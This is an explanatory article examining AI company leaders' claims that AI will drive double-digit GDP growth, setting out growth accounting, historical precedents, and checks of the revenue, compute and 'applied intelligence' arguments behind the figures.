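# Claims by AI company leaders that AI will bring double-digit GDP growth, and the reasoning behind them

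## What would ten percent growth a year mean?

Several heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said that the technology could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year or more, or fit decades of scientific progress into a few years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of about 10 to 15 percent. The economists Moll and Imas quote that figure and others from the industry in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), and answer the title's question with "Probably not." For comparison, the American economy grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (line 1)* (2026).

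### What the growth rate measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces, minus the value of those used up in producing them. The value of a loaf of bread already includes the flour, for example, so the flour isn't counted again. Real GDP excludes the effect of price changes, so it rises only when output does. Double-digit growth means that real GDP grows by 10 percent or more a year. A forecast of it should also specify which economy and for how long, because one year at 10 percent is a very different prediction from ten years at that rate.

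GDP per person, which is GDP divided by population, is a better guide to living standards than total GDP. If population grows by 1 percent and GDP per person by 2 percent, total GDP grows by about 3 percent.

A single quarter of double-digit growth would be weak evidence that the economy was growing ten percent a year. American statisticians publish quarterly growth as an annualized rate, which is how much the economy would grow over a full year if it kept up that quarter's pace. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025) lists growth of minus 28.0 percent for the second quarter of 2020 and plus 34.9 percent for the third, although output actually fell by about 8 percent and then rose by about 8 percent. Over 2020 as a whole it shrank by 2.1 percent, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)* (2025), a copy of the official annual figures. In 1950,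 annualized growth was above 12 percent in three quarters, but growth for the year was 8.7 percent.

### Where growth comes from

An economy can produce more because people work more hours, because they have more capital (machines, buildings, software) to work with, or because they get more out of the same hours and capital. Economists call output per unit of combined labor and capital total factor productivity, or TFP, and treat it as the usual measure of technical progress. To add the three sources up they weight each input by the fraction of national income that goes to it:

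output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labor share × labor growth)

The labor share is the fraction of income paid to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 60 percent for the United States, which leaves 40 percent for capital. The share changes over time. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) reports that it averaged 65.8 percent from 1948 to 2000 and had fallen to 61.3 percent by 2012.

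To illustrate the identity, suppose hours worked grow by 0.5 percent a year, capital by 2.5 percent and TFP by 1.2 percent. Output then grows by 1.2 + (0.4 × 2.5) + (0.6 × 0.5), or 2.5 percent. For output to grow by 10 percent a year with hours and TFP growing as before, the capital stock must grow by about 21 percent a year. American capital of all kinds is worth roughly three years of GDP, by Jones's figures, so this would require net investment of more than 60 percent of GDP in the first year. If capital instead grows at the same rate as output, it contributes 4 points and hours contribute 0.3, so TFP must grow by 5.7 percent a year, nearly five times its rate in the first example.

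Jones finds that output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and that TFP contributed 2.0 percentage points of that growth. This measure is broader than the one above because it credits TFP with the extra capital investment that better technology brings about. In the best long stretch, from 1948 to 1973, TFP contributed 3.2 points. For GDP to grow by 10 percent a year, TFP would have to contribute about 9 points by the same measure.

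The weights in this accounting can change. If machines take over work that people do now, capital's share of income may rise, and firms can build machines much faster than a population can grow. How far this goes depends on how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose the price of machine work halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, firms use four times as much machine work per hour of human work, and their spending on machines doubles relative to their wage bill. With an elasticity of one half, they use only about 40 percent more, and relative spending on machines falls by nearly a third. When the elasticity is below one, the input that stays scarce takes a growing share of income and limits how much the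 other inputs can add to output.

### A bigger economy or a faster one

A new technology can raise the size of the economy once, which economists call a level effect, or raise its growth rate from then on, which they call a growth effect. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a level effect. Productivity grew faster while the bulb spread, and once everyone had one, the extra growth stopped, though output per hour stayed permanently higher. Baily and colleagues expect longer-lived effects from general-purpose technologies, which spread widely and lead to many further inventions. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) gives a more current example of a level effect. Software spending is about 2 percent of the American economy, and if all software became free tomorrow, output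 would rise by only a finite amount.

A one-time gain in output and a permanent rise in growth are hard to tell apart while they are happening. Suppose an economy produces 100 and grows at 2 percent a year. Firms then spend ten years adopting an invention that brings a one-time gain of 10 percent. Growth over those years is about 3 percent, and output reaches 134. Growth then returns to 2 percent, and output after thirty years is 199. If the invention instead raised growth to 3 percent permanently, output would also be 134 after ten years, but it would be 243 after thirty.

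### The arithmetic of compounding

Growth rates look small, and their effect over time is hard to picture. An economy's doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of one plus the annual growth rate. The last three columns of the table below give the economy's size as a multiple of today's.

| Growth per year | Years to double | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
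|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 66 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 | 32,768 | about 1 billion |

Moll and Imas recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate that would require. Even becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich. They add that growth would not jump immediately, so it would have to be higher in later years. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, a tenfold rise would need about 25 percent a year for the remaining ten.

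Ten years at 10 percent produce as much growth as 48 years at 2 percent. Ten years at 20 percent produce as much as around 90 years at 2 percent. In a 2023 debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy remarked that a period that long had in the past taken people "from covered wagons to rocket ships" (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). A single year at 10 percent leaves the economy only about 8 percent larger than a year at 2 percent would, and a level effect alone could produce that gain.

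### What the record contains

Economists separate frontier growth, in countries that already use the best technology, from catch-up growth, in poorer countries that adopt technology already used elsewhere. They usually use the United States to represent the frontier. In Jones's data, US GDP per person grew by 2.03 percent a year from 1870 to 2007. Adjusted for inflation, it rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Growth was remarkably steady, with averages for the periods Jones lists ranging from 1.72 percent a year (2001 to 2007) to 2.55 percent (1995 to 2001).

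Growth in single years varies far more. Total GDP has grown by about 3.3 percent in the average year since 1930, but the annual figures that DBnomics reproduces include five double-digit years: 1934 (10.8 percent), 1936 (12.9), 1941 (17.7), 1942 (18.9) and 1943 (17.0). The first two came during the recovery from the Great Depression. Output had fallen by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and in 1936 it had only just regained its 1929 level. The other three came during the Second World War, when military orders put idle workers and plants to use. Output fell by 11.6 percent in 1946 and was still below its 1943 level in 1947.

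GDP has not grown by double digits in any year since. The closest years were 1950, at 8.7 percent, and 1951, at 8.0 percent, during the Korean War. Growth reached 7.2 percent in 1984, shortly after a recession, and 6.2 percent in 2021, after the pandemic slump. The most relevant year for AI is probably 1999, when GDP grew by 4.8 percent at the height of the internet boom, because a new technology was spreading and the economy had no slump to recover from.

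Some economies have sustained growth near 10 percent a year, though not the most technologically advanced ones. Besiroglu points to double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) gives a somewhat lower figure, saying that China, Japan and South Korea grew at around 7 percent a year for long stretches while catching up with richer societies. At that rate, an economy doubles every decade.

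These cases are weak precedent for the United States. A country far behind the frontier can buy existing machines, copy proven methods, and move people from farms into factories. Its TFP can rise quickly because other countries have already done the inventing, whereas a frontier economy has no one ahead of it to copy. The Asian record is evidence against the objection that no society could build and reorganize that fast, since several did, but it has little bearing on whether new ideas can arrive fast enough to keep a rich country growing at 10 percent. Clancy adds that a sudden influx of intelligence is not the usual explanation for any of these booms.

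### The Industrial Revolution as precedent

People who take double-digit growth seriously tend to look further back, to the Industrial Revolution. British GDP per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652. By 1850 growth had settled at about 1.02 percent a year, roughly fifteen times the earlier rate, and it never went back. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous four centuries would have been badly wrong, and on this view someone who extrapolates 2 percent growth today may be making the same mistake. Clancy (2026) gives the British figures in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* but disputes this lesson.

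*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) extends the argument to the world economy over 10,000 years. World output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400, and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The growth rate took more than six thousand years to rise tenfold the first time and about five hundred the second. A naive extrapolation of this pattern has growth reaching 30 percent a year, the level this literature calls explosive, within a few decades. One curve fitted to the data goes to infinity by 2047, which cannot be literally right. Davidson still expects some acceleration because AI could restore an old feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer,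 and AI systems could restart it by taking the place of the additional people.

Clancy objects that "fifteenfold" makes the Industrial Revolution look like a closer precedent than it is. When average growth was close to zero, a year at ten times the average was not unusual. Ten times today's 2 percent is 20 percent, a rate the United States did not reach even in 1942. He therefore measures the Industrial Revolution against the normal year-to-year swings in growth. A shift of the same size on that scale would take today's frontier economies to about 2.8 percent a year. In percentage points, British growth rose by a little under one over about two centuries, while going from 2 percent to 10 would add eight. Clancy's measure shows how far a change would stand out from ordinary fluctuations, but it does not account for what might cause the change. Still, the Industrial Revolution is much better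 evidence that growth rates can change permanently than that they can rise this much or this quickly.

The steady 2 percent is also hard to dismiss because electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived after 1870 without changing America's long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist suggests that the country may have needed all of them just to keep growing at 2 percent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts from the same record but thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

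Going by the two historical trends alone, Davidson would give more weight to the recent record for near-term predictions, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the long record for predictions further ahead. By that rule, a forecast for the 2030s should start close to 2 percent a year and move away from it only for a specific reason. Besiroglu's reason is that each earlier invention replaced only some of what people do, so the supply of workers and inventors still grew no faster than the population, but an AI that could do nearly all human work would remove that limit.

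## What exactly have AI company leaders said?

Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, has given a date by which he expects double-digit growth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has mentioned figures from 5 to 25 percent a year, mostly as possibilities. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, has named 10 percent as the growth that would prove AI's worth, not as a forecast. Press reports tend to describe all three men's statements as predictions.

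A forecast is a claim that something will happen, ideally by a given date. A conditional scenario is a description of what would follow if stated assumptions held, with no probability attached. A goal is a target, and a test is a standard for judging success. Many of the statements are looser than any of these, because the speaker says only that a number is possible.

### Dario Amodei's figures

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a scenario in which developing countries' GDP grows 20 percent a year during the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run in millions of copies. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technologies. He called this "a dream scenario—perhaps a goal to aim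 for" and "not what happens by default". He was less confident about growth than about science because he thought people constrain an economy more than they constrain invention.

Amodei writes that his dream scenario of 20 percent annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where GDP per person is about $2,000, to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. That estimate is a little optimistic. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the second figure is close to China's level, and population growth would delay reaching it further.

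In an August 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, John Collison said Amodei had talked about "the potential for a 10% annual economic growth powered by AI". Amodei began his answer with "Yeah", then talked about relatives who had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

Five more statements followed in January and February 2026. Amodei made the first in a *Wall Street Journal* interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which Chiang roughly transcribes in *Read With Me*. Amodei said that AI would lead to "very high GDP growth and potentially also very high unemployment and inequality". He said that growth of 5 or 10 percent together with 10 percent unemployment had never happened but was "not logically inconsistent at all". He used these numbers to illustrate that high growth and high unemployment can occur together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO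 Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* turned the two growth figures into a range, reporting that growth could reach "5% to 10%".

Later in the same interview, Amodei did predict fast growth in the developed world. He said growth in poorer countries should in theory be faster still, because they have catching up to do. He gave no figure then, but shortly before he had referred to "the 10% GDP growth" as if it were the expected case.

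Days later, Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that advances in science, manufacturing and finance were "almost guaranteed" to speed up growth. He was more cautious about the number, writing that "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible". He credited this range to his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But that essay's section on economic development gives 20 percent as a goal for poor countries and 10 percent as a rate several East Asian economies had already achieved. His 2026 sentence names no economy, leaves out the earlier essay's word "dream" and adds "sustained".

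The most important detail that leaders leave out is which economy they mean. In a poor country, 20 percent annual growth would be about twice the pace of the East Asian booms. In the United States, it would exceed even the wartime growth of 1942 and would have to continue year after year.

In February the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more computing capacity. Amodei answered in part that compute, the capacity used to train and run AI models, was tripling every year and could not do so forever, because the economy would not grow "300% a year". (Tripling is growth of 200 percent.) "I think we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy," he said, again tracing the range to the 2024 essay. He was using the range as a ceiling on how fast compute could eventually grow, because compute can't keep growing faster than the economy if it ever makes up most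 of what the economy produces.

Moll and Imas take their figure of 10 to 15 percent from a *New York Times* piece of 12 February, and treat it as a claim about advanced economies. A week later, at the India AI Impact Summit, Amodei again gave separate figures for rich and poor countries. He wondered aloud whether AI could bring the developed world into the "10% growth range" and whether India could see "20 or 25% growth", and said these figures sound absurd. Business Today (2026) called his remarks a "very ambitious prediction". They are closer to the 2024 essay than the statements in between were, since the highest figures are again for a country with a lot of catching up to do.

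Amodei is much more confident that AI will speed up growth than he is about how much. He told Patel that the economy "will grow much faster with AI" than it ever has, but he qualifies his growth figures with "may", "could" or "I wonder".

In Davos he described a "nightmare" in which about 10 million people, most of them in Silicon Valley, form an economy that separates from everyone else's and grows by 50 percent a year. He repeated the 50 percent figure to Patel and added that growth elsewhere might be "not that much faster than its current pace".

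Such a split would take time to produce double-digit growth for the whole country. Suppose the fast-growing part makes up 5 percent of the economy and everything else grows at 2 percent. Total growth is 4.4 percent in the first year and passes 10 percent in the fifth, once the fast part has grown to about a fifth of the economy. Most people would still live in the part that grows at 2 percent.

### When would it happen?

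Amodei told Patel he was at least 95 percent confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years, and he had a roughly even hunch that it would take only one to three. He thought AI companies might then need another year or two, or five at the very most, to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue. He found it hard to imagine this revenue not arriving before 2030.

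Amodei's revenue forecast is more specific than anything he has said about GDP, but it doesn't imply double-digit growth. World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so a trillion dollars is about 1 percent of it. A few trillion in sales, spread over several years, would add 10 percent a year to output only if customers gained far more from AI than they paid for it. He expects such large gains, for example from curing diseases, but says manufacturing, regulation and distribution will delay them.

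At the Indian summit, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that "if we are right", more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. According to The Core, he added that such progress could fundamentally reshape the global economy. Estimating a growth rate from this would require knowing how much of that capacity firms use and how much of their output depends on it.

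### Elon Musk's deadline

On 24 December 2025 Musk wrote on X that "Double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months", which means between late December 2026 and late June 2027. He added that "triple-digit is possible in ~5 years", or around the end of 2030, if "applied intelligence is proxy for economic growth, which it should be". Triple-digit growth means that the economy at least doubles in a single year. ForkLog reproduces the post in full.

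The first sentence is an unconditional forecast with a deadline. In the second, Musk describes a possibility that depends on the assumption that the economy grows about as fast as the amount of intelligence put to work. In the post, he supports this assumption only with the words "which it should be."

Even with a deadline, people may disagree about whether the forecast came true, because Musk named no country. ForkLog's article applies the forecast to the United States, and Stocktwits' *World’s Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months* inserts "[for U.S.]" into the quotation. He probably meant the United States, because official figures had shown a day earlier that the American economy was growing at its fastest pace in two years.

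He also did not say whether he meant growth after inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, real growth of about 7 percent is 10 percent growth in current dollars.

The period over which growth is measured matters even more. A rise in output of about 2.4 percent in one quarter is double-digit growth at an annualized rate, so on a generous reading, one very good quarter could fulfil the forecast. A full year of double-digit growth would have to start by June 2026 to end by 24 June 2027. "Coming" could also mean only that such a year will have started by that date, in which case nobody could check the forecast until 2028. The full-year reading is the fairest to compare with other leaders' claims, because they talk about growth per year.

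### Satya Nadella's test

In early 2025, Patel asked Nadella what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue grew tenfold. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was GDP growth. He dismissed companies' claims to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he said, according to Patel's *Satya Nadella*. Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* summarizes a March 2025 talk in which Nadella again argued for judging AI by global economic growth.

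Nadella's 10 percent is for the whole world. For the developed world he asked for 5 percent after inflation. He also mentioned 7 percent, but didn't make clear what it referred to. AI could meet this standard without double-digit growth in any rich country. If rich countries produced half of world output and grew at 5 percent, the rest would need to grow at 15 percent for the world to reach 10 percent.

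Nadella also understated how fast rich countries are growing. He put their growth at about 2 percent, or perhaps zero after inflation, but US growth is about 2 percent after inflation. Five percent would therefore be about two and a half times the current US rate.

Patel then asked why Microsoft was investing $80 billion when 10 percent world growth would seem to justify $800 billion. Nadella accepted the reasoning but said that supply and demand have to match at some point, so he watches how much customers are paying to use AI. He was not investing as though he expected 10 percent growth, but according to the podcast's description, he "does believe in 10% economic growth".

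### Jack Clark's $44 trillion

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. It is now a little over $30 trillion. *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (卞, 2026), a Chinese report of the speech, adds that Clark admitted how extravagant this sounded. He said the figure assumed continued technical progress, and that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions.

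If the figures are in constant dollars, GDP would have to grow just under 10 percent a year to go from a little over $30 trillion to $44 trillion in four years. Clark's number comes from the most extreme of three scenarios in a model that Anthropic published in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) gives $34.1 trillion for the modest scenario, which works out to about 3 percent growth a year, and between $36 trillion and $37 trillion for the middle one, or roughly 4 to 5 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic meant to illustrate various ways AI could affect the economy, not to give a definite answer.

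The headlines left out much of this. The title of Ferreira (2026), *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%*, presents the extreme scenario as something the company says AI can do. The Chinese headline attributes a GDP increase of nearly 50 percent to AI. Both percentages refer to the same $44 trillion GDP but use different baselines. The 50 percent figure compares 2030 with today. The 32 percent figure implies a baseline of about $33.6 trillion. That is slightly below the modest scenario, so it is presumably the 2030 economy without the extra boost from AI. If that is right, the Chinese headline also credits AI with several years of ordinary growth.

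The projection comes from an economic model, in which people set the assumptions about how fast AI improves and how quickly firms adopt it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) attributes it to "one internal AI model", which makes it sound as if an AI system had made the forecast.

### The statements side by side

The table lists the leaders' statements by date. The growth rate in Clark's row follows from the GDP figures he gave.

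| Date | Speaker and source | Growth per year | Economy | Horizon | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Amodei's first essay, Amodei | 20% | Developing world | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Goal |
| Early 2025 | Nadella, Patel | 10%; 5% | World; developed world | None | Test |
| 24 Dec 2025 | Musk, ForkLog | 10% or more | Not named | By 24 June 2027 | Forecast |
| 24 Dec 2025 | Musk, ForkLog | 100% or more | Not named | About 5 years | Possibility, with a condition |
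| Jan 2026 | Amodei in Davos, Chiang | 5% or 10%, with 10% unemployment | Not named | None | Possibility |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei's second essay, Amodei | 10–20%, sustained | Not named | None | Possibility |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Amodei, Moll and Imas | 10–15% | Advanced economies | None quoted | Possibility |
| Feb 2026 | Amodei, Patel | 10–20% | Not named | None | Possibility |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Amodei in India, Business Today | 10%; 20% or 25% | Developed world; India | None | Possibility |
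| 17 Oct 2026 | Clark, 卞 | Just under 10% on average | United States | By 2030 | Conditional scenario |

### Employees and former employees

Some of the highest growth forecasts come from people who do not run an AI company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers on X to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas quote both, and cite the economist Tom Cunningham's collection of growth forecasts as evidence that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders.

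Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but in the words they quote, he does not say how long each doubling would take. One doubling over the 2030s requires only about 7 percent growth a year, and two require about 15 percent, which is within Amodei's range. Musk endorsed the post and plausibly understood it to mean 100 percent a year, since he had already called triple-digit growth possible by about the end of 2030.

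## What reasoning did they give for the numbers?

Neither Amodei nor Musk has published a calculation that produces the growth rates he named. In interviews, Amodei has argued from AI companies' revenue and the growth of computing capacity, and he gave enough numbers to check both arguments. Musk offered a single premise. Nadella meant his 10 percent as a test of whether AI is worth its cost, so it needs no derivation. Clark's $44 trillion comes from a formal model, but Anthropic published it seven months after Amodei's February figures.

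### From a trillion dollars to 10 percent

Amodei made the revenue argument in the *New York Times* piece from which Moll and Imas take his figure of 10 to 15 percent. He reasoned that revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, so the AI industry will soon be adding a trillion dollars in revenue each year. Since the American economy is worth $20 to $30 trillion, he concluded that AI would add "a few percent" to growth. He then named 10 to 15 percent and said, "There's no science of calculating these numbers."

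The argument is sound up to "a few percent". A trillion dollars is 3.3 percent of $30 trillion, and 3.1 percent of the $32.5 trillion that Fortune (2026) gives for current American GDP. Adding ordinary growth of about 2 percent brings the total to roughly 5 percent. Amodei gave no reason for the other 5 to 10 percentage points.

The industry would also have to add a trillion dollars in revenue every year. If revenue rose by that amount once and then stopped rising, growth would be higher for only one year. To keep adding 3.1 percent to an economy growing at 5 percent a year, AI revenue would have to rise by more than $12 trillion over ten years, to nearly a quarter of GDP.

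The tenfold trend comes from Anthropic's sales. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or $10 billion in 2025. These are annualized rates, which scale up recent sales at the end of each year to a full year. Actual sales in 2025 were $4.6 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, which takes its quarterly figures from Anthropic's prospectus. The last column of this table shows how many times larger revenue would become if each quarter's growth continued for a year.

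| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Same pace for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | 29 times |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | 36 times |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6 times |

Growing tenfold in a year requires growth of 78 percent each quarter. Anthropic grew much faster than that in the first half of 2026 and much more slowly in the third quarter. Its third-quarter revenue was still 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Part of the slowdown came from lower prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter growth would have been about 52 percent.

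Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. At that growth rate, it would reach about $92 billion by the end of 2026, and the tenfold trend would continue for one more year. But it would reach only a little over $200 billion by the end of 2027, compared with about a trillion on the tenfold trend. At the slower rate, Anthropic alone would reach a trillion late in 2029, and the whole industry would reach it sooner.

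Amodei expected growth to slow somewhat. He told Patel that the curve would probably bend in 2026 because "GDP is only so large". In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (June 2026), he said that the first quarter's growth, 80-fold at an annual rate, would not continue. When Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute, Amodei replied that the company would go bankrupt if it bought a trillion dollars' worth for 2027 and revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold.

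### What a dollar of AI revenue adds to GDP

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company adds to GDP. Amodei calls Anthropic "an enterprise business", meaning it sells mainly to other firms. GDP leaves out what firms use up making their own products. Suppose a law firm spends $1 million on AI and sells the same legal work as before at the same price. The AI company's contribution to GDP rises by at most $1 million, the law firm's falls by $1 million, and the economy is no bigger. GDP rises only if the law firm produces more, or if the people and money it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

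Adding up the revenues of AI companies also counts some dollars twice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter. That money is revenue for the companies that rent out the computers, which are also part of the AI industry. Some of it then goes to foreign chip makers, and GDP excludes imports.

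Foreign sales complicate the comparison further. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). American GDP includes these sales as exports if Anthropic produces the service in the United States, but any gain to foreign customers beyond the price they pay raises their own countries' GDP instead. If the industry's trillion dollars comes from customers worldwide, it is also fair to compare it with world output of more than $100 trillion, to which it would add less than 1 percent.

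Other effects make revenue an underestimate of AI's contribution to GDP. If a company cuts the price of a service and people use it more, the extra use raises real GDP even if revenue doesn't grow. Customers may also gain far more than they pay. Amodei told Patel that advice to restart a computer might be worth a dollar or a few cents, while a suggestion to a drug company about rearranging a molecule could be worth tens of millions. If the drug company pays little for that suggestion, most of the gain will appear in its own output.

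To go from 2 to 10 percent growth, the American economy would have to produce an extra $2.6 trillion in the first year. If AI revenue rises by $1 trillion, each new dollar of revenue would have to come with $2.60 of extra output, or about $4.20 for 15 percent growth.

These ratios are possible. Suppose AI does a job for $10 that a firm used to pay a worker $50 to do, and that running the AI takes negligible resources. If the worker finds another job and produces $50 worth of something else, total output rises by $50, or $5 for each dollar of AI revenue. If the new job produces only $25, the ratio is 2.5, slightly too low for 10 percent growth. If the worker stays unemployed, output doesn't rise, although the AI company still receives its $10. So the revenue argument depends heavily on what displaced workers do next, and Amodei has warned of very high unemployment.

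Some of the gains he has in mind would barely appear in GDP. He told Patel that curing diseases would create an "enormous consumer surplus", the benefit people get beyond what they pay. GDP includes the price of a cure and any extra output from healthier people, but not the value of the added years of life themselves. Real GDP growth is also hard to measure when new goods appear. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI, a research organization, that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians use prices to combine very different goods, and a cure that did not exist last year has no earlier price. AI could therefore greatly improve people's lives without official figures showing 10 percent growth.

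### What tripling compute would do

Amodei's compute argument assumes growth of 10 to 20 percent rather than deriving it. If he had assumed 3 percent, the same reasoning would have given a lower ceiling on compute.

Compute could still be a cause of growth. Growth accounting can estimate how much an input contributes by multiplying its share of income by its growth. For changes as large as a tripling, economists measure growth in log points, which are 100 times the natural logarithm of the new amount divided by the old. Tripling is 110 log points, 10 percent growth is 9.5 and 2 percent growth is 2. Going from 2 to 10 percent growth therefore takes another 7.5 log points. Compute would have to earn 7.5/110 of national income, or about 7 percent, for a tripling of compute to add that much.

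It earns much less than that now. The national accounts do not list AI compute separately, but Amodei gave Patel enough figures for a rough estimate. He thought the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity (measured by the electricity it draws) in 2026, and that each gigawatt would cost $10 to $15 billion a year. If construction has tripled every year, the older capacity adds about half as much again. The total would then be 15 to 22 gigawatts, costing roughly $150 to $340 billion a year.

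If all of this were in the United States and earned just enough to cover its cost, compute's share of GDP would be between 0.5 and 1 percent. Tripling compute would then add between half a percentage point and slightly more than one point to growth. The actual US share is lower because some of the capacity is abroad.

Companies are spending more than this on construction because they pay for a data center upfront and then use it for years. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. The total is up to $520 billion, though not all of it is for AI.

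Compute's share could rise quickly. Amodei suggested that the industry might build 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029, at a cost of "multiple trillions a year". The required share, seven percent of today's American GDP, is about $2.3 trillion, so compute could reach it around then. But data centers that cost a trillion dollars a year earn a trillion only if customers pay that much to use them, so the compute argument depends on the same boom in sales as the revenue argument. The price of compute is also likely to fall as it becomes more plentiful. If the amount triples and the price falls by two-thirds, total spending on compute stays the same and so does its share of income.

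Even if customers did pay, the tripling could not last long. If compute starts at 1 percent of GDP, spending on it triples every year and the economy grows by 10 percent a year, compute would be about 7 percent of GDP after two years, 20 percent after three and 55 percent after four. Amodei is right that there is a ceiling. Compute could add enough to produce double-digit growth for a few years before reaching it, but he didn't explain to Patel how growth of 10 to 20 percent would continue after the tripling stops.

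### Does the economy grow as fast as intelligence?

Read literally, Musk's premise about "applied intelligence" means that GDP doubles when the amount of intelligence put to work doubles. He did not say how he would measure intelligence.

Musk's dates are less arbitrary than they look if one accepts his premise. Suppose AI does 1 percent of the world's intelligent work today, its contribution triples every year, and the human contribution stays constant. The total then grows by 2 percent in the first year, 6 in the second, 17 in the third, 43 in the fourth and 90 in the fifth. If GDP grew equally fast, growth would reach double digits in the third year and come close to triple digits in the fifth. If AI started at 3 percent, growth would reach double digits in the second year. Musk has not said that he reasoned this way, and nobody knows AI's actual share. But the example shows that the premise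 matters far more than the exact numbers.

For the premise to hold, AI would have to replace people in nearly all kinds of work, including physical work. Otherwise, tripling the amount of AI would not add to the total in this simple way. Firms would also have to start using new AI systems as fast as companies built them. The machines, buildings, energy and materials used in production would have to grow just as fast, or production would have to stop depending on them.

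Relaxing only the last condition makes a large difference. If intelligence counts for 60 percent of production, roughly labor's share of income, and the other inputs stay fixed, the 90 percent rise in the fifth year raises output by about 47 percent. The 17 percent rise in the third year raises it by just under 10 percent. That would still be extraordinary growth, but output would rise by less than intelligence. The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, and the gains would be smaller with a lower elasticity.

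Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue more carefully for a weaker version of Musk's idea. They argue that companies could expand an AI workforce very quickly, which would bring back increasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs more than doubles output. They also argue that automating many tasks in a short time would raise output sharply. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

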